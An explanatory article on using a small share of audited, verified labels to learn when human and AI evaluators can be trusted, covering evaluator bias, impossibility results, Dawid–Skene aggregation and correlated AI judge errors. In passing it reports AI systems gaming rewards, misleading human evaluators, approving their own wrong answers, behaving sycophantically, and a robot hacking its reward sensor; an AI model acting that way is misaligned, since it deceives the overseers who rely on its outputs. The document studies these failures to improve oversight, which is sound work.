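# Using a Small Number of Verified Labels to Learn When Human and AI Evaluators Can Be Trusted

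## What is an audit, and what can it tell us about an evaluator?

Developers train and test AI systems largely on judgments. A person or another AI model scores a system's output, compares it with an alternative, or approves or rejects it. Whoever or whatever makes the judgment is an *evaluator*, and evaluators make mistakes. An *audit* is a check that obtains a verified label for one item, such as the right answer to a question or a finding that a program works. Audits cost too much to run on every item, so one family of methods audits a small, randomly chosen share, compares the evaluators' judgments with the results, and uses the comparison to decide how much to trust the far more numerous unaudited judgments.

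The wider problem is *scalable oversight*, which means judging the outputs of AI systems when reliable judgment is too scarce or takes too many resources to apply to all of them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on objectives that a designer can evaluate but lacks the resources to evaluate often. Later writers put more weight on difficulty. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, who describe the task as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to cause problems sooner than its difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI already writes three quarters or more of their new code. Reviewers can fall behind long before the code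 becomes too hard for them to understand.

AI evaluators also differ in cost. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) estimated that grading 1,000 medical tasks cost about $133 with a strong AI judge and $0.45 with a cheap one. They used their strong judges only for testing because training with them would have cost too much.

### How judgments become training, errors included

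The best-known way to train a model on judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people judge a sample of the model's outputs. Next, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. An AI judge can replace the people, often working from a written list of criteria. In practice, developers combine several sources of feedback. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a language model's technical report, lists rule-based checkers for code and logic, AI verifiers for science and mathematics, a reward model that compares answers with a fixed reference, and an AI judge with a rubric for research reports.

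Whatever the source, training pushes the model toward outputs that evaluators reward, so the kind of mistake they make matters a good deal. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error that raises some scores and lowers others, so it roughly cancels over many items. Bias pushes scores the same way every time an output has a certain feature. Collecting more scores does not remove it, and a model in training can earn reward by producing more of the feature. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a bonus to a judge's scores for medical answers that praised themselves, then training a small language model on the results. The model's score on a medical benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training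 without the bonus raised it to 47.4. In two of their eight set-ups, however, the model never learned to exploit the planted bias.

Real judges have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for long, confident or highly specific answers, even when another answer is better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI evaluators favoured sycophantic answers, which flatter or agree with the user, about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

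People have blind spots too, and often the same ones. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which human evaluators trained a robot hand to grasp an object while watching flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. Adding more evaluators with the same view would not have helped. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with text. They trained a question-answering model using a reward model fitted to human judgments. After training, its accuracy had barely improved, but people given three minutes per question approved 65.1% of its wrong answers, up from 41.0%.

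Errors of this sort can look like progress. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, under conditions chosen to keep its accuracy low. The share of answers it approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed near 0.20. Zhou could detect this gap only by checking the model's answers against true answers that were kept out of both the judging and the training.

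The evidence from a commercial case is less clear. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably sycophantic, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had launched the update after good results in automated tests and user trials, even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

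An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. Plesner and colleagues compared a range of AI judges and found that two low-cost choices came, on average, within one to three points of the best judge they tried. They also found two judges that agreed with the strong reference judges about equally well (roughly 0.76 on a scale that ends at 1), yet training with one gave some of the best results in the study, while training with the other left the model worse than before. They did not trace the cause, but the difference suggests that knowing how often an evaluator errs is not enough without also knowing where it errs.

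### Two ancestors of the audit

Amodei and colleagues described much the same problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody will do that after every cleaning, so the robot has to train on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether dirt is visible. They called the general setting *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards but sees them on only a small fraction of episodes (attempts at the task), although its goal is to perform well on all of them.

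The agent could learn only from the episodes with a visible reward, but this would be slow. To do better, it must find easily obtained signals that predict the reward, which includes "learning the conditions under which those proxies are valid". For example, the user's reaction to the office is a good proxy unless the robot has hidden a mess under the rug. Rewards might appear on random episodes, or the agent might ask for them on the episodes where they would teach it most. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. This was a research proposal, without results. Learning when an evaluator deserves trust is the same problem, with human and AI evaluators in place of the robot's proxies and audits in place of the visible rewards.

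An older and more practical precursor to the audit comes from crowdsourcing, in which requesters pay many people online to label data piece by piece. Requesters mix questions with known answers, called gold or control questions, in with the ordinary ones. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) calls this a fundamental and widely used form of quality control. In one job on the platform CrowdFlower, workers first had to pass a test drawn from the gold questions and then were given more of them without notice. The system removed anyone whose accuracy dropped below 70% and discarded all their labels.

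In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler use control questions, whose answers are known, to estimate each worker's reliability and bias. They then use those estimates to improve the combined answers to questions whose answers are unknown. For example, if a worker always guesses a tenth too high, their answers are still useful because the error can be measured and corrected. Requesters usually prepare control questions in advance, but they can also have an expert check selected items after the labels come in, which is closer to an audit.

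### Where verified labels come from

An expert panel is the most familiar source of verified labels. In the study by Wen and colleagues, three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answer to each reading question, while the evaluators in the experiment had three minutes.

For software, a full test suite can serve as the audit. The programming problems in the same study had an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The training reward used only the two simplest tests, to imitate how the human evaluators checked programs. A program that handles small inputs but fails on large ones could earn full reward and still fail the audit.

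Some labels can be obtained just by waiting. For example, Liu and colleagues are interested in quantities such as point spreads, which are predicted winning margins in sports. Anyone can verify these predictions, but only after the match.

None of these sources is perfect. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, law and other fields, with expert annotations of the errors in them. They stress that such labels are slow and expensive to produce, yet the experts marked only 222 of 319 medical items as unambiguous and ready to use. Plesner and colleagues reserve the word "oracle" for a verifier that is always right, and regard it as unattainable. Most auditing theory nevertheless treats a verified label as true. This simplification is safer when the label comes from a test suite than when it is a disputed diagnosis.

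### Ten evaluators and fifty audits

Suppose that ten evaluators, some human and some AI, each approve or reject a language model's answers to 1,000 questions. Each answer has a 5% chance of being audited, so about 50 answers receive verified labels. This chance is called the *audit probability*, p, so here p = 0.05. Because all ten evaluators judged every answer, 50 audits give 500 comparisons between an evaluator and the truth. Choosing the audited answers at random makes them a fair sample of the rest, whereas auditing only answers that looked suspicious would not.

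The set-up resembles a simulation in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026). Two of the ten evaluators were honest, three told the truth on half of the material and reversed it on the other half, and five gave everything a high score. Audits on about 5% of rounds were enough for the learning method to learn whom to believe. The evaluators were artificial, though, so the 5% figure is only illustrative.

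The three half-truthful evaluators show why *context* matters. A context is the set of an item's observable features, such as its subject, length or difficulty, that may affect an evaluator's reliability. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 questions concern everyday facts and 100 concern drug doses. Evaluator A is right on 95% of the everyday questions and 30% of the drug questions, or 88.5% overall. Evaluator B is right on 85% of both. A *trust score*, which is an estimate of an evaluator's reliability, would rank A above B if it were calculated over all the questions. But B is far better on drug doses, where a mistake probably does the most harm. Only about five of the 50 audits will cover drug questions, so the audits will provide much less evidence about how A and B compare on those questions than on everyday ones.

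To measure the damage from trusting the wrong evaluators, Ghasemi and Crowley use *latent regret*, the total true reward lost by not choosing the best action. With R* for true reward, and a sum over all the questions so far:

latent regret = Σ [R*(best available answer) − R*(chosen answer)]

Suppose the model picks each answer from several candidates, one of which is right, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If it picks wrongly on 70 of the 1,000 questions, its latent regret is 70, even if all ten evaluators approved every pick. Someone who looked only at the approvals would put the regret at zero. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that when most evaluators err in the same direction, no method that relies only on their judgments can guarantee low latent regret.

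### Three jobs for the same audit

One use of an audit is to correct an estimate. Suppose the developer wants to estimate what share of the 1,000 answers is right, and a majority of the evaluators approves 820 of them. The majority also approved 40 of the 50 audited answers, but only 33 of the 50 were correct. The evaluators therefore overstated accuracy by 7 in 50, or 14 percentage points, and subtracting this from 82% gives an estimate of 68%. This method, called *bias correction*, improves the overall estimate but doesn't show which evaluators are unreliable or which of the 820 approvals were mistaken.

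Audits can also show which evaluators to trust. If one evaluator matched the verified label on 46 of the 50 audited answers and another on 28, the developer can give the better one more influence over the 950 answers that nobody audited. This *reweighting* changes the signal on individual answers, which training requires, but it depends on evaluators being similarly reliable on the audited and unaudited answers. For example, Evaluator A's accuracy on everyday facts would be a poor guide to its accuracy on drug doses.

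The remaining purpose of an audit is to deter careless or dishonest judging, which it can do before any result comes back. An evaluator who knows that any answer might be audited has a reason to take care over all of them. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verification. In their own proposal, an "audit" is an oral examination of whether researchers understand the work that AI did for them, but it creates the same incentive.

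## Why can agreement among evaluators not show who is right?

Two evaluators who agree on every answer may both be right every time, or they may share the same mistakes. Disagreement proves more, because if one calls an answer right and the other calls it wrong, at least one of them is mistaken, whatever the true answer is. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds an alarm on this logic. In its worked example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders each marked 25 pairs of chatbot answers as a win for one answer, a win for the other or a tie. The number of times each grader used each mark was enough to prove that they could not both be at least 50% accurate on all three marks, but not to show which of them fell short. Comparison with human experts showed that both did.

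Ghasemi and Crowley claim that judgments alone cannot guarantee low latent regret, because even unlimited feedback can fit two opposite accounts of who is honest. The argument has to cover unlimited feedback because real feedback contains a great deal of agreement and disagreement, in which a clever method might find a pattern.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

In the earlier example with ten evaluators and 1,000 questions, suppose 100 of the questions are about drug doses and all ten evaluators are right about every everyday fact. Each drug question has two candidate doses, one right and one wrong. Two evaluators, the red pair, score one dose 1 and the other 0. Another two, the blue pair, always do the reverse. The other six score both doses 0.5, so their scores don't help identify the right dose.

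Two different worlds could produce exactly these scores:

| Evaluators | Score for red's dose | Score for blue's dose | If red's dose is always right | If blue's dose is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red pair | 1 | 0 | honest | always wrong |
| Blue pair | 0 | 1 | always wrong | honest |
| Other six | 0.5 | 0.5 | uninformative | uninformative |

Any method that picks a dose for each drug question and learns only from the scores must pick red's dose with the same probability, q, in both worlds. On the first question, it has seen nothing that differs between the two worlds. The scores it then receives are also the same in both, so q must match on the second question and on every later one. The value of q may change as the method learns, but it changes in the same way in both worlds.

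Let Δ be the reward gap, meaning the difference in true reward between the right dose and the wrong one. The expected loss on one drug question is then:

if red is honest: (1 − q) × Δ

if blue is honest: q × Δ

These add up to Δ whatever q is, so the average over the two worlds is Δ/2 per disputed question. The method's total loss in the worse world must be at least as large as this average. If a share μ of all T questions is disputed, then:

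latent regret in the worse world ≥ ½ × Δ × μ × T

If a right dose is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, Δ is 1. A tenth of the questions are disputed, so the method's regret is at least 50 over 1,000 questions and at least 500 over 10,000. This regret grows in proportion to T, so the method is no better on the last drug question than on the first. If it were learning, it would make fewer mistakes over time, and its regret would grow more slowly than T.

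Tossing a coin achieves this bound, losing Δ/2 per question in both worlds. A method that favours red with q = 0.9 has an expected loss of 10 over the 100 drug questions if red is honest, but 90 if blue is. Adding more evaluators to each group does not change the bound. A good track record on other questions does not help either, because all ten evaluators have perfect records on everyday facts, and even the dishonest pair is right on 90% of questions overall.

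In this simple example, auditing a single drug question would show which world is real, because the audit's result would differ between the worlds, while the scores are the same in all of them.

### Earlier forms of the argument

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for an agent with a single reward signal. The agent moves between states (situations it can be in) and sees a reward in each, but the reward it sees may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

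Their *no-free-lunch theorem* pairs every world with a mirror world. A state whose true reward is r in the first world has a true reward of 1 − r in the mirror world, and the corruption changes to compensate, so the agent sees the same rewards in both. Over t steps, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world therefore collects 20 in the other. As a result, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Even if the robot suspects that the shower's reward is false, it cannot rule out that the reward for baking cakes is the false one instead.

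Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the theorem allows every possible kind of corruption, which removes any link between the reward the agent sees and the true one. They then showed that agents can still do badly when corruption is limited. With 100 states at risk and only two of them corrupt, an ordinary reward-seeking agent can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1, and so can an agent that reasons explicitly about which rewards might be false. Each state is the only source of evidence about its own reward, so the agent has no way to find out that a state is far worse than it looks.

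*Decoupled feedback* removes that obstacle by letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can then learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state, where the designers have ruled out corruption, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote among the observing states must be right.

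Several evaluators judging one answer are like several states that give information about another, and an audit is like an observation from a safe state. Everitt and colleagues made the second comparison, noting that the semi-supervised reinforcement learning of Amodei and colleagues meets the safe-state condition if a supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is back in the lab. Decoupling alone does not help, because without a safe state or a limit on corruption, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in the same way. Similarly, when ten evaluators agree unanimously, their agreement cannot show whether they are all right or all wrong in the same way.

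Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) argued in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that agreement cannot show which raters in a crowd are right if fewer than half are reliable. An adversary can supply raters who behave just like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, and the manager's own ratings are then the only way to tell the two groups apart.

### How a few verified points break the tie

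The feedback still has value under the two-world argument. In the drug example, it narrows the possibilities to two, though it can't show which is true. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) turned this observation into a general theory in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. When half of a dataset is real, the other half can be a copy shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. But a learner can still output two answers, one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth.

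They call this *list-decodable learning*. The learner returns at most m candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate to within a set error. This can work even when only a small share α of the data is real, because false data that resembles the real data does little harm, while false data that would shift the answer a lot forms its own cluster. For estimating an average when α is one half or less, Charikar and colleagues can guarantee that at least one candidate lies within about σ/√α of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors, where σ measures the spread of the real data. If a quarter of the data is real, that distance is about 2σ.

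In *semi-verified learning*, the learner also receives a small number of points that are known to be real, and uses them to choose from the list. About log(m) verified points are enough to choose among m candidates. Suppose each wrong candidate is wrong about half of the items, and a checker verifies items at random. Each check then eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, which is why so few checks are needed. Reducing the expected number of wrong candidates below 0.05 takes five checks with two candidates, nine with 16 and 13 with 256. Candidates that differ on fewer items take more checks to separate.

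The main theoretical reason to expect a few audits to help a lot is that the feedback has already narrowed down the possible explanations. We only need the audits to determine which of the remaining explanations is right, not to learn the answer to every question.

Feedback can be too poor for verified labels to help, though. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies evaluators who each judge r randomly chosen items as true or false, where a good evaluator is wrong about each item with probability p. If the share of good evaluators is no higher than 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the others can arrange their answers so that every combination of verdicts is equally common. The feedback then holds no information, so it yields no candidate sets of answers that verified labels could be used to choose between.

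The limit is very low when each evaluator judges many items. With ten items each, it is 1 in 1,024 if good evaluators never err, and about 1 in 58 if they err a quarter of the time. With one item each and no errors, the limit is one half. Above the limit, Meister and Valiant's method can recover almost all the true values from a number of verified labels that does not grow with the number of items. But if each evaluator judges r items, their guarantee requires on the order of nʳ evaluators, where n is the total number of items. For 1,000 items and r = 10, that is 10³⁰ evaluators, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a practical method.

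### Moving the argument to contexts

Most of this earlier work treats a source of data as good or bad throughout. Two papers by Ghasemi and Crowley model evaluators more realistically. The earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), considers methods that try to maximise average feedback. Suppose the action with the best average feedback is worse than the truly best action by Δ. A method that succeeds at maximising feedback will settle on the worse action, and will do so sooner if it learns the feedback more efficiently. Its latent regret over T rounds will be at least Δ × T minus a term that grows only about as fast as √T.

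That result leaves open whether a method that trusts evaluators less could do better, for example by looking for signs of collusion. Theorem 1 of the later paper, *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, is meant to rule this out. It assumes that a share α of the evaluators, below one half, is honest and that a region of contexts, such as the drug questions, comes up with probability μ. According to the theorem, there are then two instances of the problem that differ only in the true rewards inside the region. They produce identical feedback but have different best actions, so any method without audits would have latent regret of at least ¼ × Δ × μ × T in one of them.

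The theorem is true, but the construction printed in its proof does not work. Ghasemi and Crowley use two actions whose true rewards are ½ + Δ/2 and ½ − Δ/2, and the two instances swap which action gets which. Honest evaluators report the truth. The adversaries give a fixed report, the same in both instances, of ½ − Δ/2 for the first action and ½ + Δ/2 for the second. Putting in Δ = 0.4 and two honest evaluators out of ten gives these average scores for the first action:

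| | True reward | Two honest evaluators | Eight adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Instance 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In instance 1 the adversaries' fixed report is the truth, so all ten evaluators agree. In instance 0 the evaluators split two against eight. Because the feedback differs, a method could tell the instances apart without any audits. It would be right in both instances if it believed the evaluators when they were unanimous and the minority when they were not.

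According to the proof, swapping the instances reflects both the truth and the adversaries' report, which leaves the mixture of scores unchanged. But the adversaries' report is fixed, so only the truth changes. Even if their report changed too, the mixtures would match only if the two groups were the same size. With groups of two and eight, two evaluators would report 0.7 and eight 0.3 in one instance, but two would report 0.3 and eight 0.7 in the other. The proof also assigns the honest role at random, which hides who is honest but does not change how many evaluators give each score.

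The red and blue groups repair the proof. Of the M evaluators, a share α always reports the rewards of instance 0, another share α always reports those of instance 1, and the rest report ½ for both actions. The two groups fit within the panel whenever α is below one half. In each instance, exactly a share α of the evaluators is honest. Every evaluator's scores, including noise, follow the same distribution in both instances, so the whole record of feedback does too. The loss argument then applies unchanged.

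The repaired theorem is also stronger than the printed one. The last step of the printed proof halves (1 − q) + q to get ½, then halves it again without justification. The correct bound is ½ × Δ × μ × T.

Ghasemi and Crowley draw a corollary about methods that combine scores into one number, such as the mean, the median or a trimmed mean (which drops the extreme scores first). These methods fail in the repaired construction because, with two evaluators at 0.7, two at 0.3 and six at 0.5, all three give 0.5 for both actions.

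The repair shows that the problem can arise without a *hostile majority*, in which most evaluators err in the same direction on the items that matter. Two misleading evaluators out of ten are enough if six others give no useful information. The honest and misleading groups need to be equal in size only because the theorem holds the honest share fixed. In practice, a developer rarely knows that share. If three evaluators contradict two, the feedback looks the same whether the three or the two are honest.

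The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that feedback-only methods usually fail. Its two worlds show that the success of these methods depends on something the feedback does not contain.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result about the model in training rather than its evaluators. It compares a model that honestly reports what it believes with one that predicts what its evaluator will accept. For example, a model might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every training label is right, the two models behave identically in training, but differently on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no other basis for favoring one capable model over another may produce either. Perfect labels on easy material therefore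 don't determine how a model will behave on hard material, just as perfect records on everyday facts could not show whom to believe about drug doses.

### Assumptions that escape the result

A method can succeed without audits if an assumption rules out one of the two worlds in advance. The most familiar such assumption is an honest majority. If an item has only two possible answers and more than half of the evaluators are right about it, a majority vote is right. But the majority has to be right in every context that matters. If ten evaluators are all right about everyday facts, and these make up 90% of the questions, the assumption holds for those questions but may fail for the rest. We cannot confirm from the feedback that it holds, because a wrong majority looks the same as a right one.

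Another common assumption is that evaluators err independently, meaning that one evaluator's mistake on an item doesn't make another's more likely. Independence helps a great deal, but it is not enough to show who is right. Suppose two evaluators are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. They will agree 82% of the time, because both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. They would also agree 82% of the time if each were right only 10% of the time.

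Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, worked out the general case. Let π be an evaluator's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on items whose true answer is yes and on items whose true answer is no. With independent errors, the covariance between evaluators i and j, which measures how far their answers move together, is proportional to:

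(2πᵢ − 1) × (2πⱼ − 1)

With enough items, we can use these products to rank the evaluators. But subtracting every accuracy from 1, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, flips the sign of both factors and leaves the product unchanged, so the ranking might be exactly backwards. Parisi and colleagues resolve this by assuming, for example, that most evaluators are better than random. The red and blue pairs both satisfy independence, since one pair is always right and the other always wrong, so assuming independence does not distinguish them.

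What independence does is reduce the missing information to a single fact. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the assumptions that researchers usually add to the Dawid–Skene model, a standard model of crowdsourcing in which workers err independently. Either all workers are at least 50% accurate, or the average worker is, or one particular worker is. The last of these is a modest demand. If a developer knows that one evaluator beats chance on drug questions, and the errors really are independent, the feedback can do the rest. (The accuracy does have to be above 50%. In the drug example the average is exactly 50% if the other six guess at random, and the two worlds remain indistinguishable.)

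AI evaluators' errors are often not independent. *STRIVE* (2026) compared plausibility judgments from 11 configurations of AI judges with human judgments. On one set of 30 items, all 11 configurations missed the same five. A majority vote among the five weaker configurations scored 33%, while the best of them scored 47% alone. Voting also lowered the stronger group's score by nine points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise finds that correlated errors undermine panels of AI judges.

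Finally, a method may use knowledge of the form the errors take. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) assumes that honest annotators beat chance and follow the Dawid–Skene model, while adversaries depart from it. In principle, the method needs only slightly more honest annotators than the square of the number of possible labels (five for yes-or-no questions), however many adversaries there are. In practice, the number of adversaries it tolerates depends on what other information it has. If adversaries imitated the honest pattern of errors while defending the opposite answers, the two worlds would again be indistinguishable. The obvious source of knowledge about the form of errors is an earlier set of judgments that someone checked against the truth.

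## How well do methods that use feedback alone work?

Feedback-only methods work well when most evaluators do better than chance and make different mistakes. Human crowds often nearly meet both conditions. AI judges tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens all of these methods, though some newer ones recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Majority vote and the median

The simplest method is a majority vote. If evaluators err independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three evaluators, 90% with nine and 98% with 25. This is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It also implies that if nine independent evaluators are each right only 30% of the time, their majority is wrong 90% of the time.

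For numerical scores, the nearest equivalent is the median, or middle score. If five evaluators give an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10, the mean is 4.4 but the median is 3. Two dishonest evaluators out of five can't push the median outside the range of the three honest scores, but three can move it to any score they like. And if all five add a point for length, the median also goes up by a point.

Both methods give every evaluator the same influence. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the move from majority voting to models of each evaluator's errors as a milestone.

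### The Dawid–Skene model, worked by hand

The best-known method that uses feedback alone is the Dawid–Skene model. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The method starts with neither the true labels nor the evaluators' error rates. It guesses the labels, counts each evaluator's errors against them to estimate the error rates, and uses those rates to weight the votes and revise the labels. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

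The full model gives each evaluator a separate error rate for each true label. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analysed a simpler version in which each evaluator has a single accuracy, p, on every item. Suppose five evaluators approve (1) or reject (0) ten answers:

| Evaluator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
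|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We start by treating the majority's verdicts as the true labels. A and B each match 8 of the 10, and C, D and E each match 7, so the estimated accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

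Next we revise the labels. An evaluator with accuracy p multiplies the odds in favour of its verdict by p/(1 − p), which is 4 for A and B and 7/3 for the others. On answer 10, A and B reject while C, D and E approve:

reject: 4 × 4 = 16

approve: 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 12.7

Rejection is now slightly more likely, at 56%, so the label for answer 10 changes to 0. The other nine labels stay the same.

In the second round, A and B each match 9 of the revised labels and the other three evaluators each match 6. Their odds become 9 and 1.5, so the odds favor rejecting answer 10 by 81 to 3.4, a probability of 96%. No more labels change, so the method stops. We rounded each label to 0 or 1 between rounds to keep the arithmetic short, but the real method carries the probabilities forward. A and B outweighed the three others on answer 10 because they had agreed with the group more often on the other nine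 answers.

If we instead start from the opposite labels, as if the majority were always wrong, A and B each match 2 of the 10 and the others each match 3. When an evaluator is right only 20% of the time, its verdict is evidence for the opposite label, so every step of the calculation is reversed. The method ends with the opposite of all ten labels from the first solution, and with accuracies of 10% for A and B and 40% for the rest. This solution fits the votes exactly as well as the first.

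Gao and Zhou proved that, under suitable conditions, their version of the method comes close either to the true labels or to their exact opposites. They choose between the two by assuming that the evaluators' average accuracy is above one half. This choice is wrong if a hostile majority brings the average below one half.

For paid human crowds, the assumption is often reasonable. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites several studies in which the worst workers on crowdsourcing platforms answered at random rather than consistently choosing the wrong answer, so their answers would add noise to the result but not reverse it.

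Dawid–Skene works best in a large crowd where a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses, a case Gao and Zhou considered. With 100 experts among 10,000 workers, a majority vote is wrong on about 16% of items. If the number of experts grows more slowly than the square root of the crowd's size, the accuracy of majority voting approaches that of a coin toss as the crowd grows. Dawid–Skene can still find the experts, because they agree with one another much more than the guessers do.

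This approach does worse when reliability depends on context. Gao and Zhou proved this for a crowd with two kinds of specialist, and a smaller case with the same 900 everyday questions and 100 drug questions shows why. Five evaluators are right on 80% of the everyday questions and guess on the drug questions, and another five do the reverse. Their overall accuracies are 77% and 53%. A vote weighted by these figures gives each everyday specialist about ten times as much influence as each drug specialist, even on drug questions. The everyday specialists' guesses therefore always decide the drug questions, and the vote is right on only half of them. A plain majority vote would be right on 84% of them. The weighted vote is still better overall, at about 90% against 84%.

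### Nine AI judges and about two votes

Dawid–Skene's assumption of independent errors is a poor fit for AI judges. If three judges share a bias, the method rates all three as reliable because they often agree.

A formula from survey statistics measures how much independence a panel has lost:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of evaluators, φ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair, and n_eff is the *effective number of votes*. Averaging k correlated errors removes as much noise as averaging n_eff independent ones. n_eff equals k when the errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0) and 1 when all evaluators make identical errors (φ = 1). For any positive φ, n_eff cannot exceed 1/φ, however many evaluators we add.

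In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli applied this formula to nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges gave as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not have raised this number above about 2.6.

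A majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The best single judge was right on 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. However, an answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

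Three obvious remedies did little. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, asking the judges to reason step by step increased it, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Simulated groups of ten people gave 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but Kohli drew their labels independently for each item, so the simulation leaves out any biases that particular people share across items.

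Better aggregation did not help much either. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% on the main dataset, below the simple majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, measured against the correct labels, raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. Across four datasets, no stable method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction. This is also a warning for auditing, because the accuracy weights came from far more correct labels than a developer would usually have. On one dataset, weighting the votes with those labels gained nothing, but using them to find the best judge would have gained 6.5 points.

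Models beyond these nine also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

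Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing more accurate judges may therefore make the judges' errors less diverse. They also found that a model acting as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. This is a problem for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

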